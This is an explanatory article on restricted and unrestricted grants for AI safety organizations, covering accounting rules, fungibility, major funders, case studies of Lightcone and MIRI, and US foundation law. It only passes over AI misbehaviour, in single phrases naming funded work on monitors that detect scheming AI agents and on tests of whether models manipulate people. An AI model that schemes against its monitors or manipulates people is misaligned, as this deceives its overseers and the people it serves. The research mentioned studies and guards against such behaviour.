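# Restricted and unrestricted grants for AI safety organizations

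## What restricted and unrestricted grants are, and who makes them

AI safety organizations study how advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm and try to prevent it through technical research, policy work or training new researchers. Many are nonprofits that have little to sell and depend largely on grants and donations, which vary widely in how freely the organization can spend the money.

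A restricted grant is money that the recipient may spend only on a purpose or in a period that the funder specifies, such as a study of deception in language models or one team's salaries during 2027. An unrestricted grant is money that the recipient may spend on anything within its charitable mission. Funders usually call it general support or general operating support. It can pay for research and for core costs, which are expenses that belong to no single project, such as management, accounting, rent and fundraising.

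A funder pays a conditional grant only after the recipient meets a stated condition, such as raising an equal sum from other donors. Once paid, the money may be unrestricted, or it may carry a restriction on how the recipient can spend it.

### What makes a restriction binding

US accounting rules, set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, require a nonprofit to divide its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) into those with donor restrictions and those without. The nonprofit records a gift for a named project as restricted, then reclassifies the money as unrestricted as it spends it on that project. Only a donor can create such a restriction. If a nonprofit's own board sets aside $1M for a new office, the money still counts as having no donor restrictions, because the board can reverse its decision. A nonprofit records no income from a conditional gift until it has met the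 condition.

The distinction matters when judging how financially secure an organization is. An organization with $6M in the bank and costs of $0.5M a month appears to have a year of runway, meaning it could operate for a year on the money it has. But if donors have restricted $4.5M of that to one project, only $1.5M is left for everything else.

Legally, a restriction needs words that bind the recipient. For example, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a public benefit corporation that distributes philanthropic money, uses a template letter titled *Grant Funding Award* for grants to companies. The letter has a blank for the purpose of the grant. By signing, the recipient agrees to spend the money only on that "Restricted Purpose" unless SFC first consents in writing.

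Most applicants also send funders a budget, and a budget alone does not have this effect. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a sister body of SFC that recommends grants to charities, used to collect budgets through a form that it has since replaced, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*. It wanted an approximate budget of a page or less, plus a statement of how confident the applicant was of following it, in percentages if possible. An applicant who is "60% sure" of a spending plan has made a forecast, and a funder that invites such an answer is plainly not treating the plan as a promise. (A funder can turn a budget into a restriction by writing it into the grant agreement, so the agreement is the document to check.)

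Published descriptions of grants need the same care. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,610,178 for SeedAI, a group that works on AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* (2025) describes the money as general support, "including" work on policy approaches to AI testing and evaluation. On an ordinary reading, this wording describes what SeedAI does and why the funder likes it, and SeedAI can still spend the money on something else within its mission.

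### When a restriction changes spending

Even a binding restriction may have no effect on what an organization does. In an invented example, an organization has $2.8M for the year and wants to spend $1.8M on project A and $1.0M on project B. A donor has restricted $0.8M of the total to A. The organization spends that $0.8M on A, adds $1.0M of its unrestricted money, and still has $1.0M for B. This is the split it wanted, so the restriction changes only its bookkeeping.

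Now suppose donors have restricted $2.4M to A. That leaves $0.4M for B, so the restriction has shifted $0.6M from B to A.

A restriction changes an organization's spending only when the restricted amount exceeds what the organization would have spent on that project anyway. If R is the money restricted to project A, and A* is what the organization would spend on A if the same total came without restrictions, then the restriction shifts R − A* to the project when R is larger than A*, and zero otherwise. Fungibility is the ease with which an organization can offset a restricted grant by moving its other money elsewhere.

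As a result, a donor may pay for things other than the project the gift is restricted to. Suppose the organization had $2.0M before the $0.8M gift for project A, and would have spent $1.3M on A and $0.7M on project B. With the gift, it spends $1.8M on A and $1.0M on B. The gift has raised spending on A by $0.5M and on B by $0.3M, though the donor never mentioned B.

Restrictions from different donors add up. The $2.4M in the second case could have come from three donors who each gave $0.8M for A. Any one of those gifts would have been harmless alone, and the donors may not know that together they left B short. If B stands for core costs, the organization now has $0.4M for its managers, accountants and rent instead of the $1.0M it wanted. Many project grants include a percentage for such costs, though funders may limit it. In its old form, SFF asked charities with 100 or more employees to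 keep that share to at most 15% of the request.

A restriction can also start to bind when the organization's plans change. If A goes badly and the organization now wants to spend only $0.5M on it, the original $0.8M restriction binds by $0.3M. The organization can ask the donor to release the money, but the donor can refuse.

All of this depends on A*, which outsiders cannot observe and the organization itself may know only roughly. Published accounts show how much money donors restricted, but not how much of it was spent differently because of the restrictions. SFF's old form partly allowed for this problem. An applicant that needed $100,000 and wanted $30,000 of it from SFF could submit a plan for the whole $100,000 without working out which expenses SFF's share would cover.

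### Coefficient Giving and its donors

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in the field. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $351M to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and said it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information, also puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2026 at about $1 billion. That is a little over half of the digest's projected total for all the funders it lists, though the total includes some double counting.

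Coefficient Giving investigates and recommends grants, and donors provide most of the money. The main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Tuna said in an interview with Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that instead of hiring foundation staff at Good Ventures, the couple helped to create a separate project that other donors could use as well. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported more than $100M from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than double that in 2025 by the time it announced its new name.

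An applicant therefore needs a willing donor as well as a favourable recommendation. An earlier version of the AI governance call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, mentioned more than 20 other philanthropists interested in hearing about grants, but a footnote said that as a group they did not act on most of the recommendations they received. Good Ventures has withdrawn from some fields. A funder that leaves a field sometimes makes an exit grant, a last grant to an organization or kind of work it will no longer support.

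Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance is the clearest statement of how the organization treats the two kinds of money. The call closed on January 25, 2026; Coefficient Giving expects to run more such calls but has set no date. The call accepted proposals for research projects, training or mentorship programmes, general support and other projects. It defined general support as unrestricted funding. Coefficient Giving held requests for general support to a higher standard than requests for project money because it considered a whole organization harder to assess than one project. Applicants for general support needed a record of success and future plans close to their past work. The call told those who wanted to do something quite different to ask for a project grant.

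That last requirement makes the two kinds of grant more similar in practice. A recipient of general support is free to change course, but Coefficient Giving has chosen one that it does not expect to do so.

The call also favoured starting small. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2M a year for one or two years, with renewal, possibly on a larger scale, if the work went well. The earlier version limited general support to charities, their foreign equivalents and US social welfare organizations (501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby more freely than charities). For-profit companies could get only restricted grants, and only rarely. But that version used "organization" broadly, so a university lab could receive its own general support.

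Technical researchers could apply for more kinds of grants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety, which stopped taking applications in 2025, offered roughly $50,000 to $5M for computing bills, a single project of six months to two years, the start-up costs of an academic lab, or general support for an existing research nonprofit. Project-tied grants can be narrow. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records a grant of $2,587,634 over three years, recommended by Open Philanthropy in May 2025, for Professor Jacob Steinhardt's lab to buy computing power.

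Coefficient Giving also has two more recent routes to funding. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* notice describes a programme for capacity building, such as educational media, career advice and shared workspaces. It has no closing date, and the average grant is around $300,000. *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, seeks founders for new AI safety initiatives, but its public invitation does not specify a type of grant. Established organizations often don't need to answer a call, because Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, according to the *Bulletin*.

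### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF makes almost all its grants as general support. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* proposed $34.33M in grants, and every purpose it lists begins with "general support". Most of SFF's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF invites evaluators, called recommenders, to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and software combines their estimates into proposed grants.

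General support is often for one project or team rather than the whole institution that receives the grant. SFF recommended $754,000 in general support for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and a further $1.5M to SecureBio for "General support of SecureDNA". Similarly, $1.02M for the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, was for one of its centres. Such a grant is unrestricted for the team that uses it but restricted for the institution that receives it, so RAND could not properly spend the money on unrelated research. This arrangement is common in SFF's list because small AI safety groups often have no charity status of their own and take grants through a host charity.

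About $9.7M of the 2025 total, or 28%, was conditional. SFF introduced matching pledges that year, in which Tallinn promises to match outside donations at an agreed rate, up to a limit, and pays only as those donations come in. Recipients included Lightcone Infrastructure, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. SFF recommended $548,000 in general support for METR, of which $428,000 was a matching pledge. If the match was one to one, METR would have had to raise $428,000 elsewhere to collect the full pledge. It could then have spent both sums as it liked, unless the outside donors restricted theirs.

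SFF says it recommends grants but does not make them (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). It requires no reports and generally does not follow what recipients do afterwards, though the entity that pays may set its own requirements. SFF's fast grants, which individual evaluators can approve between rounds, usually come from a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose donor recommends where the money goes) that Tallinn has financed, or from SFC when the recipient is a company (*SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, 2025).

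The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20M to $40M in its 2026 rounds, and it kept the matching pledges. It also said that its grants by default require recipients to release intellectual property under open licences, except where publication would do harm. A grant with this requirement can still be general support, since the requirement only covers what happens to the results.

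### Programmes that pay for projects

Government and industry programmes mostly fund research, and none of the awards described here is general support. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27M for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. OpenAI contributed £5.6M of that, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project. The first awards went to 60 projects. *Strengthening AI resilience* describes a separate programme in which the institute gave 20 research projects up to £200,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reported in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that 11 recipients had shared more than $5M, each for a specific project. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents.

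Some private donors work in the same way. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended $500,000 for one team at the research nonprofit FAR.AI to develop tests of whether AI models manipulate people. SFF's 2025 list also included $919,000 in general support for FAR.AI, so it has had both kinds of money. The Founders Pledge restriction changes FAR.AI's spending only if FAR.AI would otherwise have spent less than $500,000 on those tests.

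For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was a common source of small first grants to individuals and new projects. It is closing, and EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that will make early-stage grants, typically below $150,000. Existing organizations can apply only for new projects.

### A mixed case: Resolution

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160M to Resolution, does not fit neatly into any one category. Resolution is a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment methods and uses AI to speed up the research. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution was founded in June 2026 and that news of the grant came in the second week of July. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says the grant consists of a $108M base and another $52M "conditional on a combination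 of hiring success and compute needs". The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

The $108M is unconditional, but unconditional funding can still be restricted to particular uses. Resolution names one use for part of the money, a small budget for grants to others to support outside alignment research and shared infrastructure. If the agreement requires that budget, the requirement constrains Resolution only if it would otherwise have given away less. A requirement to spend the rest on alignment research would hardly constrain Resolution, because it exists to do that research.

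The $52M, about a third of the announced sum, is harder to classify because it depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it turns out to need. Success in hiring is an ordinary condition, a milestone that releases money. Compute needs are closer to a purpose, since Resolution will presumably spend money released for computing power on computing power. Either way, the condition probably matters more here than any restriction could, because Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now and Resolution has no other donor's money to cover a shortfall.

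## The case for unrestricted funding

Restrictions matter most when an organization's plans change, and supporters of unrestricted funding think good AI safety organizations often need to change theirs. Staff at Lightcone Infrastructure and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made versions of this argument while asking for donations in late 2025. Another argument is that unrestricted funding can pay for core costs, which many project grants cover only in part.

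### Lightcone and work that nobody had planned

Lightcone runs LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. Its head, Oliver Habryka, appealed for money in December 2025 with a long public account of the year. He wrote that Lightcone prizes the ability to change course, and that it therefore grows slowly and hires generalists. He thought this had paid off in 2025, because much of Lightcone's impact had probably come from projects such as these:

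- *AI 2027* is a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. The AI Futures Project wrote it and Lightcone designed the website, which drew more than 9 million views. Habryka gives Lightcone about 30% of the credit, while the AI Futures Project's own estimate is closer to 15%.
- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Lightcone worked on its website and marketing, for which Habryka claims about 7% of the credit.
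- *Deciding to Win* is a report on reforming the US Democratic Party, published in October 2025. Lightcone built its website in a week.

A donor writing a project grant a year earlier would have had to work from Lightcone Infrastructure's late-2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. It lists things Habryka wished he had the time and money for: AI writing and tutoring tools for LessWrong, a successor to the defunct Future of Humanity Institute, better ways to direct donations, some kind of policy work, and a review system for alignment research. The list does not include the book or *Deciding to Win*, because Lightcone could hardly have predicted either. It got involved in the book launch partly because *AI 2027* had gone so well, and *Deciding to Win* had a deadline too short for most grant applications.

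*AI 2027* is a less clear-cut case. The 2024 appeal mentions in parentheses that Lightcone had started helping the AI Futures Project with its website. A donor could therefore have named that work, but would have had little reason to expect it to be among the most important things Lightcone would do in 2025.

The plans a donor could easily have named did worse. Lightcone spent about two months exploring AI tools for LessWrong, then stopped because Habryka judged that anything really good would take a huge amount of work and probably be obsolete within a year. He put the tools back on his list for 2026 because the models had improved. A 2025 grant restricted to those tools would have paid for software Habryka expected to throw away, or gone unspent until the donor agreed to release it.

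In Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal, Habryka had warned that donors often get anchored on its current plans, and that quite likely none of the listed projects would become a substantial focus over the next year or two. He did not argue that project grants would have prevented the 2025 work, but that is a fairly safe inference from comparing his two appeals.

However, the three projects are not equally good evidence for unrestricted donations. The *Deciding to Win* team paid Lightcone the market rate, so that job required only staff who could drop everything for a week. The AI Futures Project paid around $100,000 for *AI 2027*, less than Lightcone spent on salaries for the work, and Lightcone covered the difference from its other money. *AI 2027* is therefore the better example of flexible funding paying for something that no donor had asked for.

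Habryka also complained that many of the newer grant programmes, such as those from AI companies and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, can pay only for research. These programmes cannot fund LessWrong, because it is infrastructure where researchers publish and argue, even if their own grantees use it heavily. Strictly speaking, this is an argument for wider eligibility rather than unrestricted funding, since a grant restricted to running LessWrong would also solve the problem. But Habryka knows of few institutions that will pay for such infrastructure, and Good Ventures no longer accepts recommendations to fund Lightcone, which now depends mostly on individual donors.

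### A budget with no slack

Lightcone spent $3.1M of donations in 2025. Lighthaven cost $3.6M to run and earned $3.2M, so donations covered the remaining $0.4M. About $1.7M went to LessWrong and the other projects, and $1M went to a mortgage interest payment that Lightcone had deferred from 2024.

Habryka estimated that Lightcone, which had no overdue payment to make in 2026, needed about $2M to continue as it was, and he aimed to raise $3M. It could barely survive on $1.4M by borrowing against a building it owns next to Lighthaven. If it raised less than that and had no firm promises of more, he expected to close the organization and start selling the campus. Lightcone had less than a month of runway when he wrote.

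SFF had promised to add 12.5% to the first $2.6M in donations, up to $325,000. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), showed $1,457,155 raised towards a $2M goal, though Lightcone also accepts gifts in other ways.

For an organization this close to shutting down, restrictions can determine whether it survives. Suppose Lightcone had raised its $2M, but donors had restricted $0.8M to a new project with new staff. It would have had $1.2M for everything else, which is below the level at which Habryka expected to close. If existing staff could do the new project as part of their normal work, the restricted money would cover some of their salaries and the shortfall would be smaller. But a donor could not tell from the total raised which of these situations Lightcone was in.

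### MIRI and work that is hard to check

MIRI was founded in 2000 and spent most of its history on technical research into how to build AI smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. It now works mainly to persuade governments and the public that nobody should build such systems yet. During its 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs over several years and what they had cost, and Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied.

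Sabien repeated a colleague's joke: wages are for people who can prove the value of their labour within an hour, and the colleague, who couldn't, was on a salary. Sabien thought a similar principle applied to MIRI, which wants to try a range of unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one exhaustively. If donors pay only for work whose effects are quick and easy to trace, an organization will tend to neglect projects whose value takes longer to appear or is harder to demonstrate.

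Suppose project A costs $100,000 and reliably produces 1 unit of good, while project B costs the same and has a 5% chance of producing 40 units but otherwise produces nothing. B produces 2 units on average, twice as much as A, but a funder that judges each project by its results will soon stop paying for projects like B because most of them fail. An organization that can run twenty such projects has about a 64% chance of at least one success, if their outcomes are independent.

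This comparison depends on the 5% figure, though. If the real chance is 0.5%, B produces 0.2 units on average, a fifth as much as A. After a string of failures, a donor cannot easily tell whether the organization is making good long-shot bets or bad ones.

Sabien accepted part of this, writing that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give less of their money to MIRI because MIRI doesn't intend to become that predictable. The commenter wasn't satisfied, and pointed out that other organizations whose projects constantly change still explain which past projects worked and how they know.

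Sabien then named the 2025 book and MIRI's work on agent foundations (theoretical research on how an intelligent agent can reason and make decisions) as clear successes. Sabien also named a large research push that produced essentially nothing but that Sabien still thought had been the right bet. MIRI's internal estimates of its chances seemed pretty accurate to Sabien. A record of those estimates would be much stronger evidence than an employee's impression of them, and MIRI could provide one without giving up its flexibility.

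### How reserves carried MIRI through a change of strategy

MIRI's recent history probably best illustrates what flexible money can do. In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7.7M recommended by Open Philanthropy. The grant and the rest of an earlier one would cover roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021. The new grant was for general support, although MIRI planned to expand its research team and Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI intended to use the money for ongoing research and activities.

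Eight months later, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan while continuing some research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it turned to policy and communications, and MIRI (2024) said in a strategy update that these would probably take priority over research from then on. Its new policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

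Two large gifts in 2021 helped to pay for all this. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes $15.6M from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and $4.4M from Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The only restriction on the larger gift was on timing. MIRI could spend at most $2.5M of it a year from 2021 to 2024, and the last $5.6M became available in 2025.

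The time limit affected how fast MIRI could spend the gift, but it did not tie the money to the research that MIRI was about to scale back. Because of the limit, more than a third of the gift was left in 2025, two years into the new strategy. If the donor had restricted the gift to alignment research, MIRI would have needed permission to spend most of it on the new work, and might not have received it. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) said it did not know how many of its alignment research funders would also support communications and policy.

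MIRI's reserves also lasted longer because its spending fell from $7.7M in 2020 to $5.4M in 2022 as it cut back research, and because its investments did well in 2024. It ended that year with a projected $16M, enough for just over two years. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, so it could hire communications and policy staff before learning whether donors liked the new strategy.

MIRI aims to keep two years of spending in reserve so that it can hire people and start long projects without constantly raising money (MIRI, 2025). In late 2025, it expected to finish the year with $10M in reserve and to spend about $8M in 2026, which left it $6M short of its target.

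The appeal raised a little over half of that. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8M and SFF matched $1.6M of it, for a total of $3.4M. More than two thirds of the donors' money arrived in the last week of December. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9M, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10M. Altogether, MIRI's reserves roughly tripled.

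The SFF match was general support, but MIRI's announcement doesn't include the terms of the two later gifts, so they can't count as examples of donors choosing to give unrestricted money. They do show how uneven MIRI's income is. Without reserves, MIRI would have started 2026 with $3.4M from its appeal and an $8M budget, and waited to see whether a large donor came forward.

### Core costs

The core-cost argument applies even to an organization whose plans never change. Suppose a project has $100,000 in direct costs, for researchers and computing power, and $25,000 in core costs. If a funder pays the direct costs plus 10% of that amount for core costs, the grant comes to $110,000, and the organization has to find the remaining $15,000 elsewhere.

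Winning more grants of this kind makes the problem worse. Ten such projects bring in $1.1M and leave a gap of $150,000. Only unrestricted money, or a grant specifically for core costs, can fill that gap. An organization without either has to leave its accounts, management or fundraising understaffed, or turn down project grants it would otherwise want.

Core costs can be much higher than 25% of direct costs. For 2026, MIRI projected $2.6M for operations, $3.2M for outreach and $2.3M for research, which puts operations at about 47% of the other two combined. Project grants that paid for all the outreach and research, plus 10% for overhead, would have contributed $0.55M to operations and left about $2M uncovered. This is only a rough guide, because MIRI could probably charge some of its operations budget, such as office space for researchers, directly to projects.

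A funder could also close the gap by paying the full $125,000 in the first example and keeping the restriction. This removes much of the argument for unrestricted funding, but an organization still has to pay its rent and its accountant between project grants. The true core cost of a project is also hard to agree on. If the accountant already has time to spare, one more project may add far less than $25,000 to the organization's costs, and a funder might reasonably refuse to pay the full share. With unrestricted funding, the two sides don't have to agree on a figure.

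### Drift and weak projects

One objection to unrestricted funding is that it also lets an organization pursue bad ideas, or spend years without much direction. Critics could point to examples at both organizations. Lightcone spent about eight staff-months in 2025 rebuilding the LessWrong software, a decision that Habryka says was controversial among his staff. He also says it's not obvious that the attention *AI 2027* received did more good than harm, although he thinks it did.

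Judging by its yearly figures, MIRI spent at least $10.8M in 2021 and 2022, while it was looking for a new plan. It still did some research and published a good deal about its views in those years, but few donors would have given it a project grant for regrouping. In a footnote to MIRI's strategy update, a staff member named Lisa disagreed with the plan it eventually chose, arguing that MIRI had more to offer through research in the medium to long term. Unrestricted funding left the choice of plan to MIRI's leaders, whereas donors with restricted grants would have had some say in it.

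Restrictions are a poor defence against weak projects, though, because the project named in the grant may turn out to be weak. If Open Philanthropy had restricted its 2020 grant to the research programme that MIRI began in 2017, the restriction would have prevented drift, but it would also have limited the money to work that MIRI's own leaders thought had failed.

A funder can also limit its losses by controlling the size and length of its grants. Open Philanthropy did this with MIRI. In 2016 it had strong reservations about MIRI's research and found the quality hard to judge, so it recommended only $500,000. A year later it recommended $3.75M over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support*, 2017), and the $7.7M grant followed in 2020. At each renewal it could have reduced or ended its support without telling MIRI which projects to run.

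A funder's ability to stop giving works best as a check when the organization needs the next grant fairly soon. MIRI's reserves weakened this check considerably. If a funder had lost confidence in 2022 and stopped giving, MIRI would not have had to change anything for years.

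## The case for tying grants to projects

A donor who doubts that an organization will respond to the threat of losing support can instead specify in advance what the money is for. This appeals most to donors who like only part of the organization's work.

### Donors who like only part of an organization

Lightcone has several such donors. One commenter on its 2024 appeal called LessWrong a clear success but feared that new features might be making it worse, and asked whether people could donate to Lightcone's projects separately. Another, whom Lightcone quoted at length a year later, would happily recommend donating to Lighthaven but thought LessWrong might be doing harm by drawing writers away from independent blogs. This commenter wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organizations. A third wanted Lighthaven and LessWrong separated so that they could give more to LessWrong.

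Habryka said in 2024 that donors had no real way to choose between Lightcone's projects. Its core staff move between them, and he guessed that about 65% of their time would go to LessWrong in the coming year, though this could change drastically. If someone convinced him that more work on the site was pointless, he would probably keep the team and give it other work.

When the question came up again in 2025, he agreed that this was "a bundling problem, though a pretty common one". He pointed out that someone who wants to invest in Google DeepMind has to buy shares in all of Google. He didn't want to promise not to start new projects. He also doubted that restricted gifts would affect his decisions, because Lightcone was very unlikely to receive more money for LessWrong than it already planned to spend on it.

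The figures support him, since LessWrong costs more than $1M a year. Restricting a gift to Lighthaven could even help fund LessWrong, the project this donor wanted to avoid. A $300,000 gift for Lighthaven alone would have been smaller than the venue's 2025 shortfall, so it would have freed $300,000 of other donations for LessWrong.

However, this reply assumes that Lightcone would raise the same total either way. One person who gave it $100,000 in 2024 gave nothing in 2025, partly because they were unenthusiastic about its newer projects, though they still thought LessWrong was great. They might have given something if they could have restricted the gift to LessWrong, although they also wondered whether Lightcone should continue in its current form. An organization that accepts restricted gifts may raise more even if the restrictions never change how it divides the money.

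Better information can sometimes achieve the same thing. Another donor gave only $500 in 2024, partly because they believed most of the money would go to the Lighthaven venue rather than the LessWrong website. Habryka and another commenter explained that the venue nearly paid for itself and that most donations supported LessWrong and Lightcone's other work, and the donor then doubled the gift. Habryka also encourages donors to say which projects they prefer when they give. He says he cares about their views, but he doesn't promise to follow them.

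### Donors who regret a gift

Donors may also learn after giving that an organization has a policy they dislike. In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin (2025) objected to how Lightcone rents out its venue, Lighthaven. Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Samin also reported that Habryka was willing to rent it, perhaps at a higher price, to AI companies that wanted to recruit for capabilities work (making AI systems more powerful). Samin somewhat regretted a past donation he had made to thank Lightcone for the venue. Some of his friends had donated because they saw Lighthaven as a place that helps humanity survive, and they also regretted it.

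Habryka replied that this was technically true, but that everything depended on the surcharge, which might be three or four times the usual cost of hosting such an event, or more. He argued that at a high enough price the company would lose more than it gained, so even someone who opposed its work would have reason to rent to it. In a later exchange under Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 appeal, he added that an outside group had invited Altman, and that banning speakers he disagreed with would put heavy pressure on everyone around him to conform.

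Samin then quoted a 2024 comment in which Habryka said he would rent to AI companies for a fair price "and maybe somewhat more as a tax", which doesn't sound like a multiple of the usual cost. Habryka said that his policy had not changed and that the surcharge depended on the client. He said he would probably give DeepMind's alignment team a discount and charge an OpenAI capabilities team much more. A donor who had read only the venue's website, which mentions improving "humanity's long-term trajectory", could not have known any of this.

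A restriction probably wouldn't have helped these donors. They wanted to support Lighthaven, so restricting their gifts to it would have made no difference. Samin said he wouldn't feel particularly bad about paying for LessWrong, but a gift restricted to the website would probably have freed other money for the venue.

A promise about conduct would have protected them better. Lightcone could promise in a grant agreement never to rent Lighthaven for capabilities recruiting, no matter whose money pays for the building. It couldn't get around that promise by moving money between projects. But a large funder is much more likely to get such a promise than someone giving $1,000, and Lightcone would lose rent that it could have spent on safety work.

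### Comparing, monitoring and stopping

A grantmaker can also judge a defined project more easily than a whole organization. In its earlier call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving wanted research applicants to state which questions they hoped to answer and which related questions they would not address. It wanted applicants for general support to show signs of good management, such as up-to-date accounts and projects finished on time and within budget. Two well-run organizations could both meet that standard, leaving a grantmaker little basis for choosing between them.

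If two groups offer to test whether 20 AI models can help a novice make a dangerous virus, one for $300,000 and the other for $450,000, a funder can compare their prices and methods. After six months, it can check how many models the chosen group has tested. If it pays in three equal instalments, it can stop after the first and lose only a third of the money. If it had given general support instead, the same group might report that it had tested five models, hired a policy director and advised two governments, and the funder would have to decide what that was worth.

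Funders can also stop general support, by paying in instalments or refusing to renew. A project grant mainly adds an agreed standard for deciding when to stop. But it also means that the organization needs permission to drop a project it no longer believes in, and that its staff spend more time on reports. If ten project grants each require 30 hours of separate budgeting and reporting a year, that is 300 hours, or about seven and a half weeks of one person's time. With general support, all ten funders could read the same annual report.

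Monitoring is also only as good as the grantmaker's judgement. One critic, who spent five years refereeing grant competitions for homelessness services and later ran an AI policy group, looked through the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found essentially nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. The critic also did not expect them to learn much on the job, at least in AI governance. The funder of a governance paper may never find out whether it made a catastrophe less likely, whereas a funder of malaria programmes can see whether infection rates fall.

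The critic wanted AI safety funders to write down their criteria, give each one a weight and explain any exceptions. In the homelessness competitions, for example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing all the apartments it had pledged and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance.

This critique is more useful as advice than as evidence. A survey of careers can't establish that the grantmakers chose badly, and the critic may be biased, having depended on donors in this field and felt that they never said what they expected. If the critic is right, though, project grants have a serious drawback, because they give more of the decisions to grantmakers who may be poor at making them. General support would leave the choice of projects to the organization, although the grantmaker would still have to choose the organization.

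Scoring would probably suit project grants better than unrestricted ones, since it needs specific results to count. But it could reward the wrong results. An AI policy group that earned points for each meeting with congressional staff would have a reason to hold many meetings, whether or not they changed anything.

### What US law requires

For some recipients, the law largely determines whether a grant is tied to a project. US private foundations, which are charities usually funded by one person, family or company, face restrictions that individual donors do not. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes a foundation at 20% on grants that break its rules, and at a further 100% if the foundation does not correct the problem in time.

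A foundation's grants must serve a charitable purpose. For most grants to organizations that are not public charities, including for-profit companies, the foundation must also exercise "expenditure responsibility". Under section 4945(h), this means making reasonable efforts to see that the recipient spends the grant only on its stated purpose, obtaining full reports from the recipient, and reporting to the Internal Revenue Service. Treasury regulation 53.4945-5 also requires an inquiry before the grant and a written agreement in which the recipient promises to repay anything it doesn't spend on that purpose. Regulation 53.4945-6 generally requires a recipient that isn't a charity to keep the money in a separate fund.

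A private foundation therefore can't give an AI safety company money to spend however it likes, even if the foundation trusts the company. This paperwork may be among the "logistical reasons" Coefficient Giving gave for expecting grants to companies to be rare. The same rules prevent a private foundation from giving truly unrestricted support to a 501(c)(4) social welfare organization. When Coefficient Giving offered such groups general support, it presumably expected the money to come from donors who are not private foundations.

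The rules on lobbying, by contrast, favor unrestricted grants. Public charities may lobby within limits. A charity that has chosen the spending test in section 501(h) and spends $1M a year on its mission may spend up to $175,000 of that on lobbying. But a private foundation owes tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying, and even an oral agreement counts as earmarking.

Under regulation 53.4945-2(a)(6), a foundation can give a public charity general support without owing this tax, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. The foundation owes nothing even if the charity later decides to spend some of the grant on lobbying.

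The regulation also limits a foundation's total grants to a project in a given year to the part of that year's project budget that is not for lobbying. If a charity plans a $500,000 campaign for a law on AI testing, including $150,000 of lobbying, a foundation can safely give the campaign up to $350,000. It could give the same charity $500,000 in general support without working out how much of the budget is for lobbying.

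A foundation that wants to help an AI policy charity is therefore often better off giving general support. It can lose this advantage by forbidding the charity to spend any of the grant on lobbying. The law doesn't require that restriction for a grant to a public charity. The issue matters less for groups that mainly publish nonpartisan research or comment on regulations, which don't normally count as lobbying under these rules.

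### Between the two kinds of grant

Funders can restrict a grant to one programme and still leave its staff free to run it. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of an Open Philanthropy grant page, describes a $150,000 grant for a MIRI programme that gave stipends and guidance to programmers considering a move into AI safety. MIRI could decide whom to help, but it couldn't spend the money on its own theoretical research. Open Philanthropy also gave $100,000 over two years, through MIRI, as general support for AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about AI.

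A funder can also give general support for several years and set dates for reviewing it. The recipient can then hire people for longer than a year, and the funder can reconsider at each review. Grants can overlap too. Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years to the three-year grant it had made to MIRI in 2017, so MIRI didn't have to wait until the first grant ended to learn whether it would get more.

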